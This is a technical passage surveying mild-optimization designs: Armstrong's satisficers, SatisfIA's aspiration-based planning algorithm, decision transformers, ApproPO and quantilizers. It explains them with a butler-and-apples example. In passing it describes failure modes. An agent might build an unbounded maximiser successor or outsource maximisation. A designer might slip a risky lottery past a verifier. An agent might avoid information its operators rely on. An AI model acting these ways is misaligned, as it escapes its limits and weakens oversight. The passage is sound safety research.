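Let *u* be the utility that this agent should raise, and *v* any other utility. Armstrong wanted the agent's existence to make little difference to a maximiser of *v*, and wanted that maximiser to gain little from trading with the agent or changing the agent's goal. The agent should also give no effective help to a maximiser of *u* or effective resistance to a minimiser of *u*. The condition about help matters most for successors, because building a maximiser of *u* helps it a great deal.

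One reply pointed out that an ordinary satisficer would use all its resources against a minimiser that pushed *u* below its threshold. Armstrong said he wanted to avoid this behaviour. Another reply questioned the idea that disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone is hardly more work than just making the paperclips, the agent may carry out whichever plan its search finds first. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he wanted to penalise such side effects directly.

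Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, proposed a way to get these properties from two maximisers with opposed goals:

- The designer maximises *u* − *v*. It can act only by designing a satisficer, and it doesn't know what *u* and *v* are, only that the highest possible value of *u* is easy to approach.
- The verifier maximises ε*u* + *v*, where ε is a small positive number. It can only approve or veto the design, and it decides as if it will later be free to maximise *v* itself.

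Let Δ*u* and Δ*v* be the expected changes that the satisficer would cause. The verifier approves the design only if

εΔ*u* + Δ*v* ≥ 0.

If *u* runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, the verifier will accept a loss of at most 0.001 in *v*. The designer doesn't want *v* to rise but doesn't know what *v* is, so Armstrong hoped it would produce a satisficer that left almost everything alone.

This scheme needs an upper limit on *u*. If *u* could rise by a million, the verifier would accept a loss of 1,000 in *v*. In the discussion under *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong acknowledged that if *u* were unbounded, the designer might be tempted to build a maximiser of *u* and count on the verifier to accept it.

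A commenter called jessicata raised a more serious problem, that both maximisers consider only expected values. Suppose the satisficer tosses a coin to decide whether to give control of the world to an agent that raises *v* by 100 or to one that lowers it by 100. The expected change is zero, so both maximisers approve, although *v* is certain to change a lot. She argued that a designer could adjust the odds to make this work for almost every *v* at once. A different maximiser would then take over, probably with a goal far from human values. Another commenter proposed dropping the two maximisers and having the AI maximise E[*u*] − (E[*v*] − *v*₀)², where *v*₀ is the expected value of *v* if the AI does nothing. This is simpler, but it also permits the coin toss.

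### Adding an upper bound

In 2017 Armstrong separated two faults in satisficers. They aren't reflectively stable, because a satisficer can design a successor that isn't one. They also aren't reflectively consistent, because in cases like Sally's a satisficer prefers to become a maximiser. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes an agent meant to avoid turning into a maximiser, at least directly. This doubly bounded satisficer has two bounds, *q* < *r*, and accepts a policy π only if

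*q* ≤ E[*U* | π] ≤ *r*.

A commenter on the 2011 post had suggested something very similar, an agent that is satisfied only when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. The upper bound changes the incentive because a policy can now fail by getting too many. If the butler has to get between 2.5 and 3.5 expected apples, it can walk and buy three, but it can't simply turn itself into a maximiser that buys six.

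Armstrong didn't claim that the design was useful, and some of its behaviour is odd. In his main example, the agent will see two random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and then choose one as its utility. Always taking the larger number gives 2/3 on average, and choosing by coin toss gives 1/2. For a very narrow range, what the agent should do depends on where the range lies:

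| Centre of the range | A policy that meets it | Would always taking the larger number meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Toss a coin | No |
| 25/48 | Take the larger if both exceed 1/2; otherwise toss a coin | No |
| 2/3 | Always take the larger | Yes |

*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* gives 19/48 for the second policy, but this is a slip. Both numbers exceed 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6. Half the time only one of them does, and a coin toss averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter a coin toss averages 1/4. The total is

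¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

The correction doesn't affect Armstrong's point, which is that no natural utility function has this policy as its maximum.

When the range is around 1/2, the agent may be better off not seeing the numbers. Before it looks, each number is worth 1/2 on average, so it can pick either. After looking, it can get an expected value of 1/2 only if one number is above 1/2 and the other below, which happens half the time. If it takes the larger number in all other cases, its overall average is 13/24 (about 0.54), which is outside the range. It should therefore commit in advance to choosing by coin toss, or avoid looking if it can't commit.

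When the range is around 2/3, the agent has to look, because a blind choice is worth only 1/2, and it has to commit to taking the larger number every time. It then acts exactly like a maximiser, since its range is at the top of what it can achieve. An upper bound therefore restrains the agent only if it is low enough to exclude the best available policy.

Armstrong's companion post gives a case in which the agent can keep its design. The agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and needs an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6. One action, picked at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent chooses from the other two. It can wait to see which action is removed, take the 5 if it is still available, and otherwise toss a fair coin to choose between the 0 and the 10. Its expected utility is 5 whichever action is removed, so it has no reason to change its design.

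Now suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. If chance removes the 11, the agent can't get an expected utility above 4, and its behaviour is undefined. If it took the 0 in that case and aimed for 5 in the other two, it would average only (0 + 5 + 5)/3 ≈ 3.3. Armstrong concluded that the agent would want to modify itself beforehand. It could commit to choosing at random from whatever is left, which would average 5. It would not become a maximiser, because that would average (4 + 11 + 11)/3 ≈ 8.7, which is too high.

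Armstrong noted that an agent never loses by learning something if it can first rewrite itself to ignore the information. An agent that can't do this may have a reason to stay ignorant. In his example, an agent wants its confidence in some claim to stay between 40% and 60%, but a videotape would settle whether the claim is true, so the agent may do best not to watch it. This tendency would be bad in an AI whose operators rely on it to notice when a plan is going wrong.

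### What the upper bound leaves open

The upper bound applies to an average, so the agent can still build a maximiser some of the time. Armstrong acknowledged this in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, where he described the failure as a mixture of an extreme policy and an inefficient one. The butler could toss a coin and either build a successor that buys six apples or stay at home, for an expected three apples. If the successor would bring home *M* apples and the alternative is none, the butler can build it with any probability *p* for which

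*q* ≤ *pM* ≤ *r*.

With an upper bound of 3.5, the butler could build a successor that would bring home a billion apples with a probability of at most 3.5 in a billion. This protection gets stronger as the successor becomes more productive, but the butler could avoid it through deliberate waste. A successor that grows a billion apples and burns all but three stays within the range every time. So does one that buys three apples and then maximises something else. A commenter suggested putting a range on the variance as well as the average, which could rule out the billion-apple gamble but not these two successors.

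Another commenter feared that the agent would gather ever more resources to make its chance of staying in the range 99.999% instead of 99.9%. Armstrong replied that it doesn't have to. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a policy that gives a utility of 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 0.9. Doubts about the agent's sensors or calculations might lower this to 0.89, which is still in the range. But nothing stops the agent from gathering the resources either, so he concluded that the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

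The intervals that SatisfIA uses as aspirations also put an upper bound on an expected value. The project's ban on maximising covers only the agent's own decisions, and the team concedes that an agent might "outsource" maximisation or cause it in some other way. Preventing this would require another rule, "do not cause maximization by other agents", which the team in 2024 considered beyond the project's scope.

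## How an aspiration-based agent reaches a target or a range

Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer has a test for acceptable policies but no method for finding one. SatisfIA's planning algorithm finds an acceptable policy one step at a time. The simplest version aims for a single expected Total, such as 2.5 apples. Later versions aim for a range, or for several metrics at once.

### The world model and the feasibility interval

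The agent plans with a world model, which specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, except that it predicts how much each step will change the evaluation metric instead of assigning the usual reward. These changes add up to the Total.

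The number of states is finite, and the agent can never return to a state it has left, so every task must end and the agent can work backwards from the end. The agent can still return to the same place, because the description of a state can include the time. Being at home in the morning and being at home in the evening are then different states.

Before it acts, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected Totals that are still attainable from each state. These are the two ends of the state's feasibility interval. Let P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and let δ be the expected change in the metric during that step. When the task is over, nothing more can change, so both ends are zero. For every earlier state, the lower end comes from

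lo(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [δ + lo(*s*′)],

lo(*s*) = the minimum of lo(*s*, *a*) over all actions *a*,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The upper end, hi, follows the same rules with a maximum in place of the minimum. In the apple market, this gives each action the following interval:

| Place | Action | Lowest expected apples | Highest expected apples |
|---|---|---|---|
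| Market | Buy one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Market | Buy two packs | 6 | 6 |
| Home | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Home | Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Home | Walk | 3 | 6 |

The interval for the market is therefore 3 to 6, and the interval for home is 0 to 6.

An aspiration is achievable exactly when it lies in the interval for the starting state. Values outside the interval are unattainable by definition, and the agent can achieve any value inside it by randomising once at the start. To get 2.5 apples, for example, the butler would follow the maximising policy throughout with probability 2.5/6 = 5/12, and the minimising policy otherwise.

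SatisfIA's researchers reject this method because they think it would be catastrophic for safety. An agent that had to return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that make the expected temperature equal the target. The researchers wanted a method that also takes moderate actions.

### The steps of the algorithm

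Suppose the agent is in state *s* with aspiration *E*. It then does the following:

1. For each action, it finds the number in the action's feasibility interval that is closest to *E*. This number is the action's aspiration.
2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose aspiration *E*₋ is at most *E*, and an over-achieving action, whose aspiration *E*₊ is at least *E*.
3. It chooses the over-achieving action with probability *p* = (*E* − *E*₋)/(*E*₊ − *E*₋), and the under-achieving one otherwise. If *E*₋ and *E*₊ are equal, any probability will do.
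4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the new state *s*′.
5. It works out how far up the action's interval the action's aspiration was, as a fraction λ between 0 and 1. Its new aspiration is the same fraction of the way up the new state's interval: *E*′ = lo(*s*′) + λ × [hi(*s*′) − lo(*s*′)].

Step 2 always has a solution because the action that attains the lower end of the state's interval has an aspiration at or below *E*, and the action that attains the upper end has one at or above *E*. Often many pairs are suitable, and the agent can use a safety criterion to choose among them.

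Step 1 keeps each action's aspiration as close to *E* as possible so that the Total doesn't vary more than it has to. Suppose the butler can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in all. Whatever it does on the first day, one apple in all is still possible, so both actions get an aspiration of 1. The butler can do either, then buy an apple on the second day if it hasn't already bought one. If step 1 rescaled the aspiration instead, as step 5 does, the two actions would get aspirations of 0.5 and 1.5. The butler would toss a coin on each day and end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

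But moving an aspiration to the end of an interval has a drawback. Whenever an action's interval doesn't contain *E*, choosing that action makes the agent behave like a maximiser or a minimiser of the metric for the rest of the task. Suppose there is also a stall near home that sells one or two loose apples. If the butler's aspiration is 2.5, the aspiration is 2 for the stall and 3 for walking to the market, so the butler may toss a coin between them. It must then buy as many apples as it can at the stall, or as few as it can at the market.

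### Two trips for 2.5 apples

Without the stall, an aspiration of 2.5 becomes 0 for staying at home, 2.5 for taking the bus and 3 for walking.

Suppose the butler picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6. If it walks, its aspiration at the market is 3, so it buys one pack.

Now suppose the over-achieving action is the bus. The bus's aspiration is exactly 2.5, so *p* is 1 and the butler certainly takes the bus. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, its new aspiration is a quarter of the way up the interval for wherever it ends up. If it reaches the market, this is

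3 + ¼ × (6 − 3) = 3.75.

The butler then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise, because ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 6 = 3.75. If the market has closed, both the interval and the aspiration contain only 0. The average over both cases is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

Both methods get 2.5 apples on average, but the bus trip is much less predictable. With the bus, the butler brings home no apples a third of the time, three apples half the time and six apples a sixth of the time. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4.25, compared with 1.25 when the butler either walks or stays at home.

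The butler also has to remember its aspiration. A maximiser only needs to know that it is at the market, because buying two packs is best however it got there. The aspiration-based butler buys one pack if it walked, but sometimes buys two if it took the bus.

### Why the average comes out right

If the world model is correct and the aspiration is in the starting state's interval, the expected Total is guaranteed to equal the aspiration. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where the expected Total and the aspiration are both zero. For each earlier state, it assumes that the agent will meet every aspiration it might have after the step taken there. Two conditions must then hold for the agent to meet its aspiration in that state too.

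First, choosing between two actions must give the right average. It does, because step 3 sets *p* so that

(1 − *p*) × *E*₋ + *p* × *E*₊ = *E*.

Then the new aspirations, averaged over the possible next states, must add up to the aspiration of the chosen action. They do because the agent uses the same fraction λ in every next state:

Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [δ + lo(*s*′) + λ × (hi(*s*′) − lo(*s*′))] = lo(*s*, *a*) + λ × [hi(*s*, *a*) − lo(*s*, *a*)].

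The right-hand side is the action's aspiration, by the definition of λ. Aspirations also stay feasible throughout, because a fraction between 0 and 1 always gives a point within the new interval.

Step 5 doesn't subtract the apples the butler has just received because the intervals already account for them. An action's interval includes the change during that step, and the next state's interval doesn't. If an action has only one possible outcome, step 5 amounts to subtracting what the agent received, but plain subtraction can fail when chance is involved. On the bus trip, the butler has no apples yet when it arrives at the market, so subtraction would leave its aspiration at 2.5. It would buy one pack, the closest it could get, and average only 2 apples over all its trips. The algorithm instead makes it aim for 3.75 to make up for the days when the market is closed.

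### Aiming for a range

If the household is happy with an expected number between 2 and 3, the butler can use nearly the same algorithm with intervals as aspirations. In step 1, each action gets the interval closest to the state's aspiration that fits inside the action's feasibility interval. This interval is as wide as the state's aspiration if the feasibility interval is wide enough, and otherwise fills the whole feasibility interval. Steps 2 and 3 use the midpoints of these intervals, and step 5 rescales the two ends separately.

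For walking, the closest interval to [2, 3] that fits is [3, 4], with midpoint 3.5. Staying at home still has an aspiration of 0. To get 2.5, the midpoint of [2, 3], the butler walks with probability 2.5/3.5 = 5/7. The expected number of apples is then between 5/7 × 3 ≈ 2.1 and 5/7 × 4 ≈ 2.9, which is within the range.

The guarantee requires that no action's aspiration interval be wider than the state's. If the midpoints of the two actions' intervals also average to the midpoint of the state's interval, then any expected values the agent gets within the actions' intervals will average to a value inside the state's interval.

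In this version, the agent's average always equals the midpoint of the range, so the range gives it no freedom over that average. Step 3 chooses the probability to match the midpoints, and rescaling both ends preserves them, so the proof for a single number also applies to the midpoint. At the market, the butler has an aspiration of [3, 4] and buys a second pack with probability 1/6, which brings its overall average to 5/7 × 3.5 = 2.5. The range also makes this trip less predictable than the trip for exactly 2.5 apples, since the butler now comes home with six apples about 12% of the time. To benefit from the range, the agent needs a different rule for the probabilities.

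### Several metrics at once

Dima and colleagues give such a rule in an algorithm that also handles several metrics. Orders often involve more than one. For example, *AISC project SatisfIA AI that satisfies without overdoing it* describes an AI butler that should make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most ten minutes and for at most one dollar, with at least a 95% chance of success.

With *d* metrics, the attainable expected Totals form a convex set in *d* dimensions instead of an interval. Suppose the household also cares how long the butler walks, and that going to the market takes 40 minutes on foot but the bus needs only 10 minutes of walking. The five basic plans then give these averages:

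| Plan | Expected apples | Minutes of walking |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bus, buy three | 2 | 10 |
| Take the bus, buy six | 4 | 10 |
| Walk, buy three | 3 | 40 |
| Walk, buy six | 6 | 40 |

The butler can reach any point in the four-sided shape around these five points by choosing at random between plans. In larger problems this shape can have a huge number of corners, so computing with it directly would take too long. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simplex inside it. A simplex is the simplest solid shape in *d* dimensions, which is a line segment for one metric, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. It has *d* + 1 corners, each the result of one reference policy.

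Suppose the household wants an average of 2.5 apples and 22.5 minutes of walking. The triangle whose corners are staying at home, walking for three apples and taking the bus for six contains this point, because

¼ × (0, 0) + ½ × (3, 40) + ¼ × (4, 10) = (2.5, 22.5).

Replacing the corner for three apples on foot with the one for six leaves the aspiration outside the triangle. The agent can use only reference policies whose simplex overlaps the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues prove that such policies exist for every feasible aspiration and can be deterministic and memoryless.

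The agent could choose one of the three reference policies at random and follow it throughout, but this would again be a lottery between extremes. It instead decides afresh at each step:

1. For each corner of the state's simplex, it lists the actions whose own simplex meets the straight line from the centre of the aspiration set to that corner.
2. It picks one candidate action from each list, plus a free candidate from all the available actions.
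3. For each candidate, it shifts a copy of the aspiration set until it fits inside the action's simplex, and shrinks it if necessary.
4. It finds probabilities for the candidates such that the average of the shifted sets lies inside the original aspiration set. Among all such probabilities, it uses those that make the free candidate most likely.
5. It chooses an action with these probabilities, observes the new state, and shifts and shrinks the action's aspiration into that state's simplex.

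Step 4 always has a solution because the shifts point towards all the corners of a simplex around the centre. The agent can therefore make them cancel out. With one metric, it mixes the free candidate with at most one other action that pulls the average in the opposite direction.

Shrinking the range lets the agent have more freedom now in exchange for less later. Suppose the household wants 2 to 3 apples, the butler's free candidate is walking, and the counteracting action is staying at home. If the butler shifts the whole range, walking's aspiration is [3, 4], and the butler can walk with probability at most 3/4, because ¾ × 4 = 3. If the butler shrinks the range to half its width, the aspiration is [3, 3.5], and the butler can walk with probability up to 6/7. If the butler shrinks the range to a single number, the butler can walk every time but must then buy exactly one pack.

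To spread this freedom over a task, Dima and colleagues suggest limiting the scale of the aspiration set at each step to

(1 − 1/*T*)^(1/*d*),

where *T* is the number of steps left. With ten steps left, the set loses at least a tenth of its volume, then at least a ninth of what remains, and so on until it is a single point. If nothing else shrinks the set, it loses the same volume at each step.

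The agent also has to shrink the set after it acts. With one metric, it could rescale both ends of the interval, because the low ends of the next states' intervals average to the original low end, and the high ends to the original high end. With several metrics, rescaling can stretch the set in different directions in different next states, and the average of the stretched sets may stick out of the original set. Shifting and shrinking avoids this. Dima and colleagues also describe a variant that cuts off whatever sticks out of the simplex instead of shrinking the set. This leaves a larger set, but each cut can add sides, so the agent may have to keep track of more and more corners.

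The same framework also handles probabilities. If a metric is 1 when an event has happened by the end of the task and 0 otherwise, its expected Total is the probability of that event. A household could ask for at least a 95% chance of apples and at most a 1% chance of a broken window, if both can be met together.

### What the algorithm costs

Dima and colleagues prove upper limits on how long each step takes. If the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time at most proportional to *d*⁴ times the number of actions, where *d* is the number of metrics. Updating the aspiration afterwards takes time at most proportional to *d*³. Both limits also depend on the numerical precision, but not on the number of states. Doubling the number of metrics multiplies the first limit by 16 and the second by 8.

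But the limits also grow with the number of corners of the aspiration set, and many natural orders produce sets with many corners. A separate range for each of *d* metrics gives a box with 2^*d* corners, which is 32 for the tea order and over a million for an order with twenty metrics. The agent could aim for a simplex inside the box instead, but it would reject some results that the household would accept.

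Before acting, the agent must also compute the value of every reference policy in every state. The time this takes is proportional to the number of combinations of state, action and next state in the world model. It takes little time for the apple market, but a detailed model of a whole city could have far too many combinations.

To find the reference policies, the agent starts with a feasible point inside the aspiration set and an arbitrary direction, and looks for a policy whose result lies roughly in that direction from the point. It then looks in directions opposite to the results it has found so far, until some *d* + 1 of the results surround the point. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number of attempts grows in proportion to *d*.

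They tested this on randomly generated problems with ten time steps, two actions in each state and two possible outcomes per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics, *d*, from one to eight, and the average number of attempts was always below 2*d* + 1, the number expected if the results fell in completely random directions. With one metric, this is like tossing a coin until both sides have come up, which takes three tosses on average. Real tasks may need more attempts than random ones because their metrics are often closely related.

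An earlier sketch of the method, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, used reference policies that each maximise some weighted sum of the metrics. The later search is aimed at the aspiration itself, but it measures angles, so its result can depend on the metrics' units. For example, counting money in cents instead of euros could change the agent's reference policies and therefore its behaviour.

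### When a satisficer stops maximising

An instruction to get at least 2.5 expected apples is the same as an aspiration of [2.5, 6], since 6 is the most the butler can get. Satisficing is therefore the special case in which the upper end of the aspiration is the highest attainable value.

Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts as a satisficer under their algorithm, and so is free to maximise, may not remain one. Suppose the butler's free candidate is the bus, whose interval is [2, 4]. The aspiration shrinks to that interval. To keep the average at 2.5 or more, the butler takes the bus with probability 1/2 and otherwise walks, with an aspiration of [3, 6].

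If the butler walks, it arrives at the market with the aspiration [3, 6] and may still buy six apples every time. If it takes the bus, the centre of its aspiration moves from 3, the middle of the bus's interval, to 4.5, the middle of the market's. The width remains 2, so its aspiration at the market is [3.5, 5.5]. The upper end is below 6, so the butler can buy six apples with probability at most 5/6.

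This happens because the interval for the market is wider than the interval for the bus, which also has to allow for the market being closed. If an action's outcome is certain, its interval is as wide as the next state's. In a world without chance, the butler would therefore remain a satisficer unless it deliberately shrank its aspirations. The restraint is real, but it depends on how uncertain the action was. A satisficer could go on to maximise after a dangerous action with a certain outcome, but not after a harmless bus ride. If the agent instead rescaled both ends of its interval, as in the simpler version, [2, 4] would become [3, 6] at the market and the agent could still maximise.

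### What the guarantee requires

All these guarantees assume that the world model is correct. If the bus reaches the market only half the time, a butler that takes the bus will get 1/2 × 3.75 ≈ 1.9 apples on average instead of 2.5. It would still get 2.5 by walking with probability 5/6, because that plan doesn't depend on the bus. The algorithm has no built-in preference for the plan that depends on fewer uncertain facts.

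The aspiration also has to be feasible. No policy gets seven expected apples from this market, so an agent that got as close as possible to seven would maximise. An order for exactly six would also make the agent maximise, since only the maximising policy meets it. The algorithm allows moderate behaviour only if the household asks for an amount well inside the feasibility interval, so someone has to know roughly where the interval begins and ends.

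The guarantee covers only averages. A butler that made the tea at 50°C half the time and at 100°C the other half would meet the temperature range on average, but every cup would be too cold or too hot. Adding metrics, such as the probability that the tea is between 70 and 80°C, can fix some of this, but each addition makes planning require more computation.

The agent finds its feasibility interval by optimising. To aim for 2.5 apples, it first works out how to get as many as possible and as few as possible. It doesn't have to carry out either policy in full, but a program that computes the maximising policy contains much of what a maximiser needs. SatisfIA researchers note that the agent could use two more moderate reference policies instead. For example, staying at home and walking for three apples give the interval [0, 3], which still contains 2.5. The proof still holds because it doesn't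 require the ends of the interval to be extremes. But the agent can then guarantee fewer targets, and somebody has to supply the moderate policies.

Dima and colleagues also observe that an agent whose overall goal is to maximise something can have aspirations as subtasks. Such an agent could give moderate goals to many aspiration-based agents, and each one's guarantee would hold, but the system as a whole would still be a maximiser.

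### Learning to hit a requested total

Some agents learn from examples to aim for a requested total reward, without a world model. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to predict an agent's next action from its past states, past actions and a desired return (the total reward for the task). During the task, the system tracks the "return-to-go", which *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) defines as the requested return minus the rewards received so far.

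That is the plain subtraction that fails on the bus trip. Chance also causes a deeper problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling game in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others give random rewards. A decision transformer fails at this game even with unlimited data, because it learns from gambles that happened to succeed. The same could happen with apples. Suppose the training records contain equal numbers of trips on foot and by bus, all aiming for six apples. The bus arrives only two-thirds of the time, so 40% of the successful trips were by bus. A system that imitated the successful trips when asked for six apples would take the bus 40% of the time and get 5.2 apples on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* concludes that such systems can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance.

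Decision transformers often miss the requested return even in standard tests. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) asked several versions for a range of returns in simulations of walking, hopping and running robots. They measured the typical gap between requested and actual scores, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Averaged over nine datasets, the gap was 21.4 points for the original design and 18.6 for the one in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*. With the running robot, many versions did almost the same thing whatever return they were asked for.

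Yang and Zhang's own method reduced the average gap to 9.0, although the return-aligned design did better on two of the three hopping datasets. Their method trains a second network to estimate each action's value, and penalises the transformer whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. The running robot then ran faster for high requests and more slowly and cautiously for low ones.

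But the method doesn't limit how high a return the agent will pursue. Yang and Zhang prove, under simplifying assumptions, that as the requested return grows without limit, the agent's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value. They consider this an advantage, and researchers normally test these systems by requesting a very high return. A decision transformer can therefore be a target-seeking agent or an approximate maximiser, depending on the return its user requests.

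*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to SatisfIA's goals. Its algorithm, ApproPO, looks for a policy whose expected measurements lie in a given convex set, and it learns from experience instead of planning with a known model. It works like a repeated game between two players. In each round, one player picks a direction in which the measurements might be outside the set, and the other trains an ordinary reinforcement learner with a reward for moving them in the opposite direction. After *T* rounds, ApproPO returns a mixture of all the policies it has trained.

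If the set is reachable, the distance between the mixture's expected measurements and the set shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, apart from a remaining error that depends on how well the learner performs and how accurately it measures the results. When the aim is only to get into the set, the learner can use any policy with a reward of at least zero in each round instead of maximising its reward, so a satisficer can do the training.

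Miryoosefi and colleagues tested ApproPO on a small simulated Mars rover that had to reach a goal without hitting rocks. ApproPO learned to keep the discounted probability of a crash below 0.2 about as quickly as an existing method that maximised reward under the same safety limit. It could also make the rover spread its visits more evenly over part of the map, which the other method could not.

To use the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random before it starts and follows it throughout. The average over many runs is in the set, but each policy may be far outside it, as in the lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Dima and colleagues' algorithm can change course at every step. They also expect it to need only about *d* rounds of learning when the reference policies have to be learned, while ApproPO may need up to 1/ε² for an error of ε. But this comparison relies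 on their unproven conjecture about the search for reference policies. ApproPO also has the advantage of being designed for worlds whose rules the agent doesn't know.

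## Choosing among acceptable plans

A butler that aims for 2.5 expected apples can take the bus, or it can walk on most days and stay at home on the others. According to Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, maximising usually leaves only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones. Aiming for an exact average leaves a slice through the space of possible policies, and aiming for a range leaves a solid region of that space.

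The agent can choose among these policies at random, or it can favour those that do well on a safety criterion, a measure of safety that doesn't depend on the task.

### Picking from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer needs an objective *U*, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution γ that gives every action a probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent then does the following:

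1. It ranks the actions by their expected value of *U*.
2. It goes down the list from the top until the actions it has passed have a total base probability of *q*. If the last action only partly fits, only that part counts.
3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the agent becomes more like a maximiser limited to actions that the base distribution sometimes produces.

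Suppose the butler's objective is the number of apples, and its base distribution comes from the habits of a human shopper who very occasionally strips a neighbour's apple tree.

| Plan | Expected apples | How often the shopper does it |
|---|---|---|
| Strip the neighbour's tree | 50 | 0.1% |
| Walk, buy six | 6 | 9.9% |
| Take the bus, buy six | 4 | 10% |
| Walk, buy three | 3 | 40% |
| Take the bus, buy three | 2 | 20% |
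| Stay at home | 0 | 20% |

With *q* = 0.1, the butler chooses between the first two plans. A maximiser would strip the tree every time, but the butler does so with probability 0.1%/0.1 = 1%, and otherwise walks and buys six.

Taylor's main result limits the harm that the objective leaves out. Let *Q*(*a*) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. Inside the top fraction, the quantilizer divides each base probability by *q* so that the total is 1, and it never takes any other action. So for every action,

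*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the hidden harm from action *a*, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much.

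If stripping the tree does as much harm as losing 200 apples, and nothing else does any harm, the bound is exact:

| Agent | Chance of stripping the tree | Expected apples | Expected harm | Apples minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 0.1% | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 6.4 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10% | 10.4 | 20 | −9.6 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 50 | 200 | −150 |

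The 0.1-quantilizer does best among these agents. But if the harm were equivalent to losing 1,000 apples instead of 200, imitation would score 1.6 and the 0.1-quantilizer −3.6. Before choosing *q*, the designer therefore needs a rough idea of how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour does.

Taylor also showed that no other agent with the same bound can achieve a higher expected value of the objective. If an agent must respect the bound whichever actions are harmful, it can't give any action a probability above γ(*a*)/*q*, because all the harm might come from that one action. It then maximizes the expected objective by giving the top-ranked actions this maximum probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

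The same limit applies to building successors. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is less likely to build a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. If the shopper would build a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer would do it at most one time in 10,000. This protection depends on correctly estimating the probability of very rare actions, which is hard because the records contain few examples of them.

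### What the bound assumes

The bound compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it is useful only if the base distribution is fairly safe. The base distribution also has to include some actions better than the usual ones. An almost perfect model of the shopper might predict her next trip with near certainty, leaving the butler almost nothing to choose from.

Taylor's result also assumes that the hidden effects are never good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. It splits an agent's true performance into the objective *U* and a hidden reward *I*, which can be negative. The human demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that their average hidden reward is at least −*k* for some known *k*. This allows a teacher to forget to mention some mistakes, as long as she doesn't make them often herself.

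If the hidden reward of an action is never more than *c*, the quantilizer's average true performance is at least

E[*U*] − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*,

where E[*U*] is the quantilizer's own average of *U*. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, hidden effects can cost at most 10 units if *c* is zero, but up to 55 if *c* is 5. The guarantee gets weaker because many good hidden effects in the demonstrations could be cancelling out a few terrible ones, and the quantilizer might select only the terrible ones.

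If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −*c*, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee than quantilizing, since maximising loses at most *c* and imitating loses at most *k* on average. If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey argues that this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, since ordinary actions can have enormous consequences later. He leaves open whether Taylor's assumption fits some narrower but still important tasks.

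Carey shows that an agent can fail badly if it maximises a weighted sum of the objective and a bonus for acting like the demonstrator, because it tends to settle on a single action. If the agent always does something that the demonstrator does one time in a million, its expected harm can be a million times hers. A quantilizer avoids this because its limit applies to each action separately.

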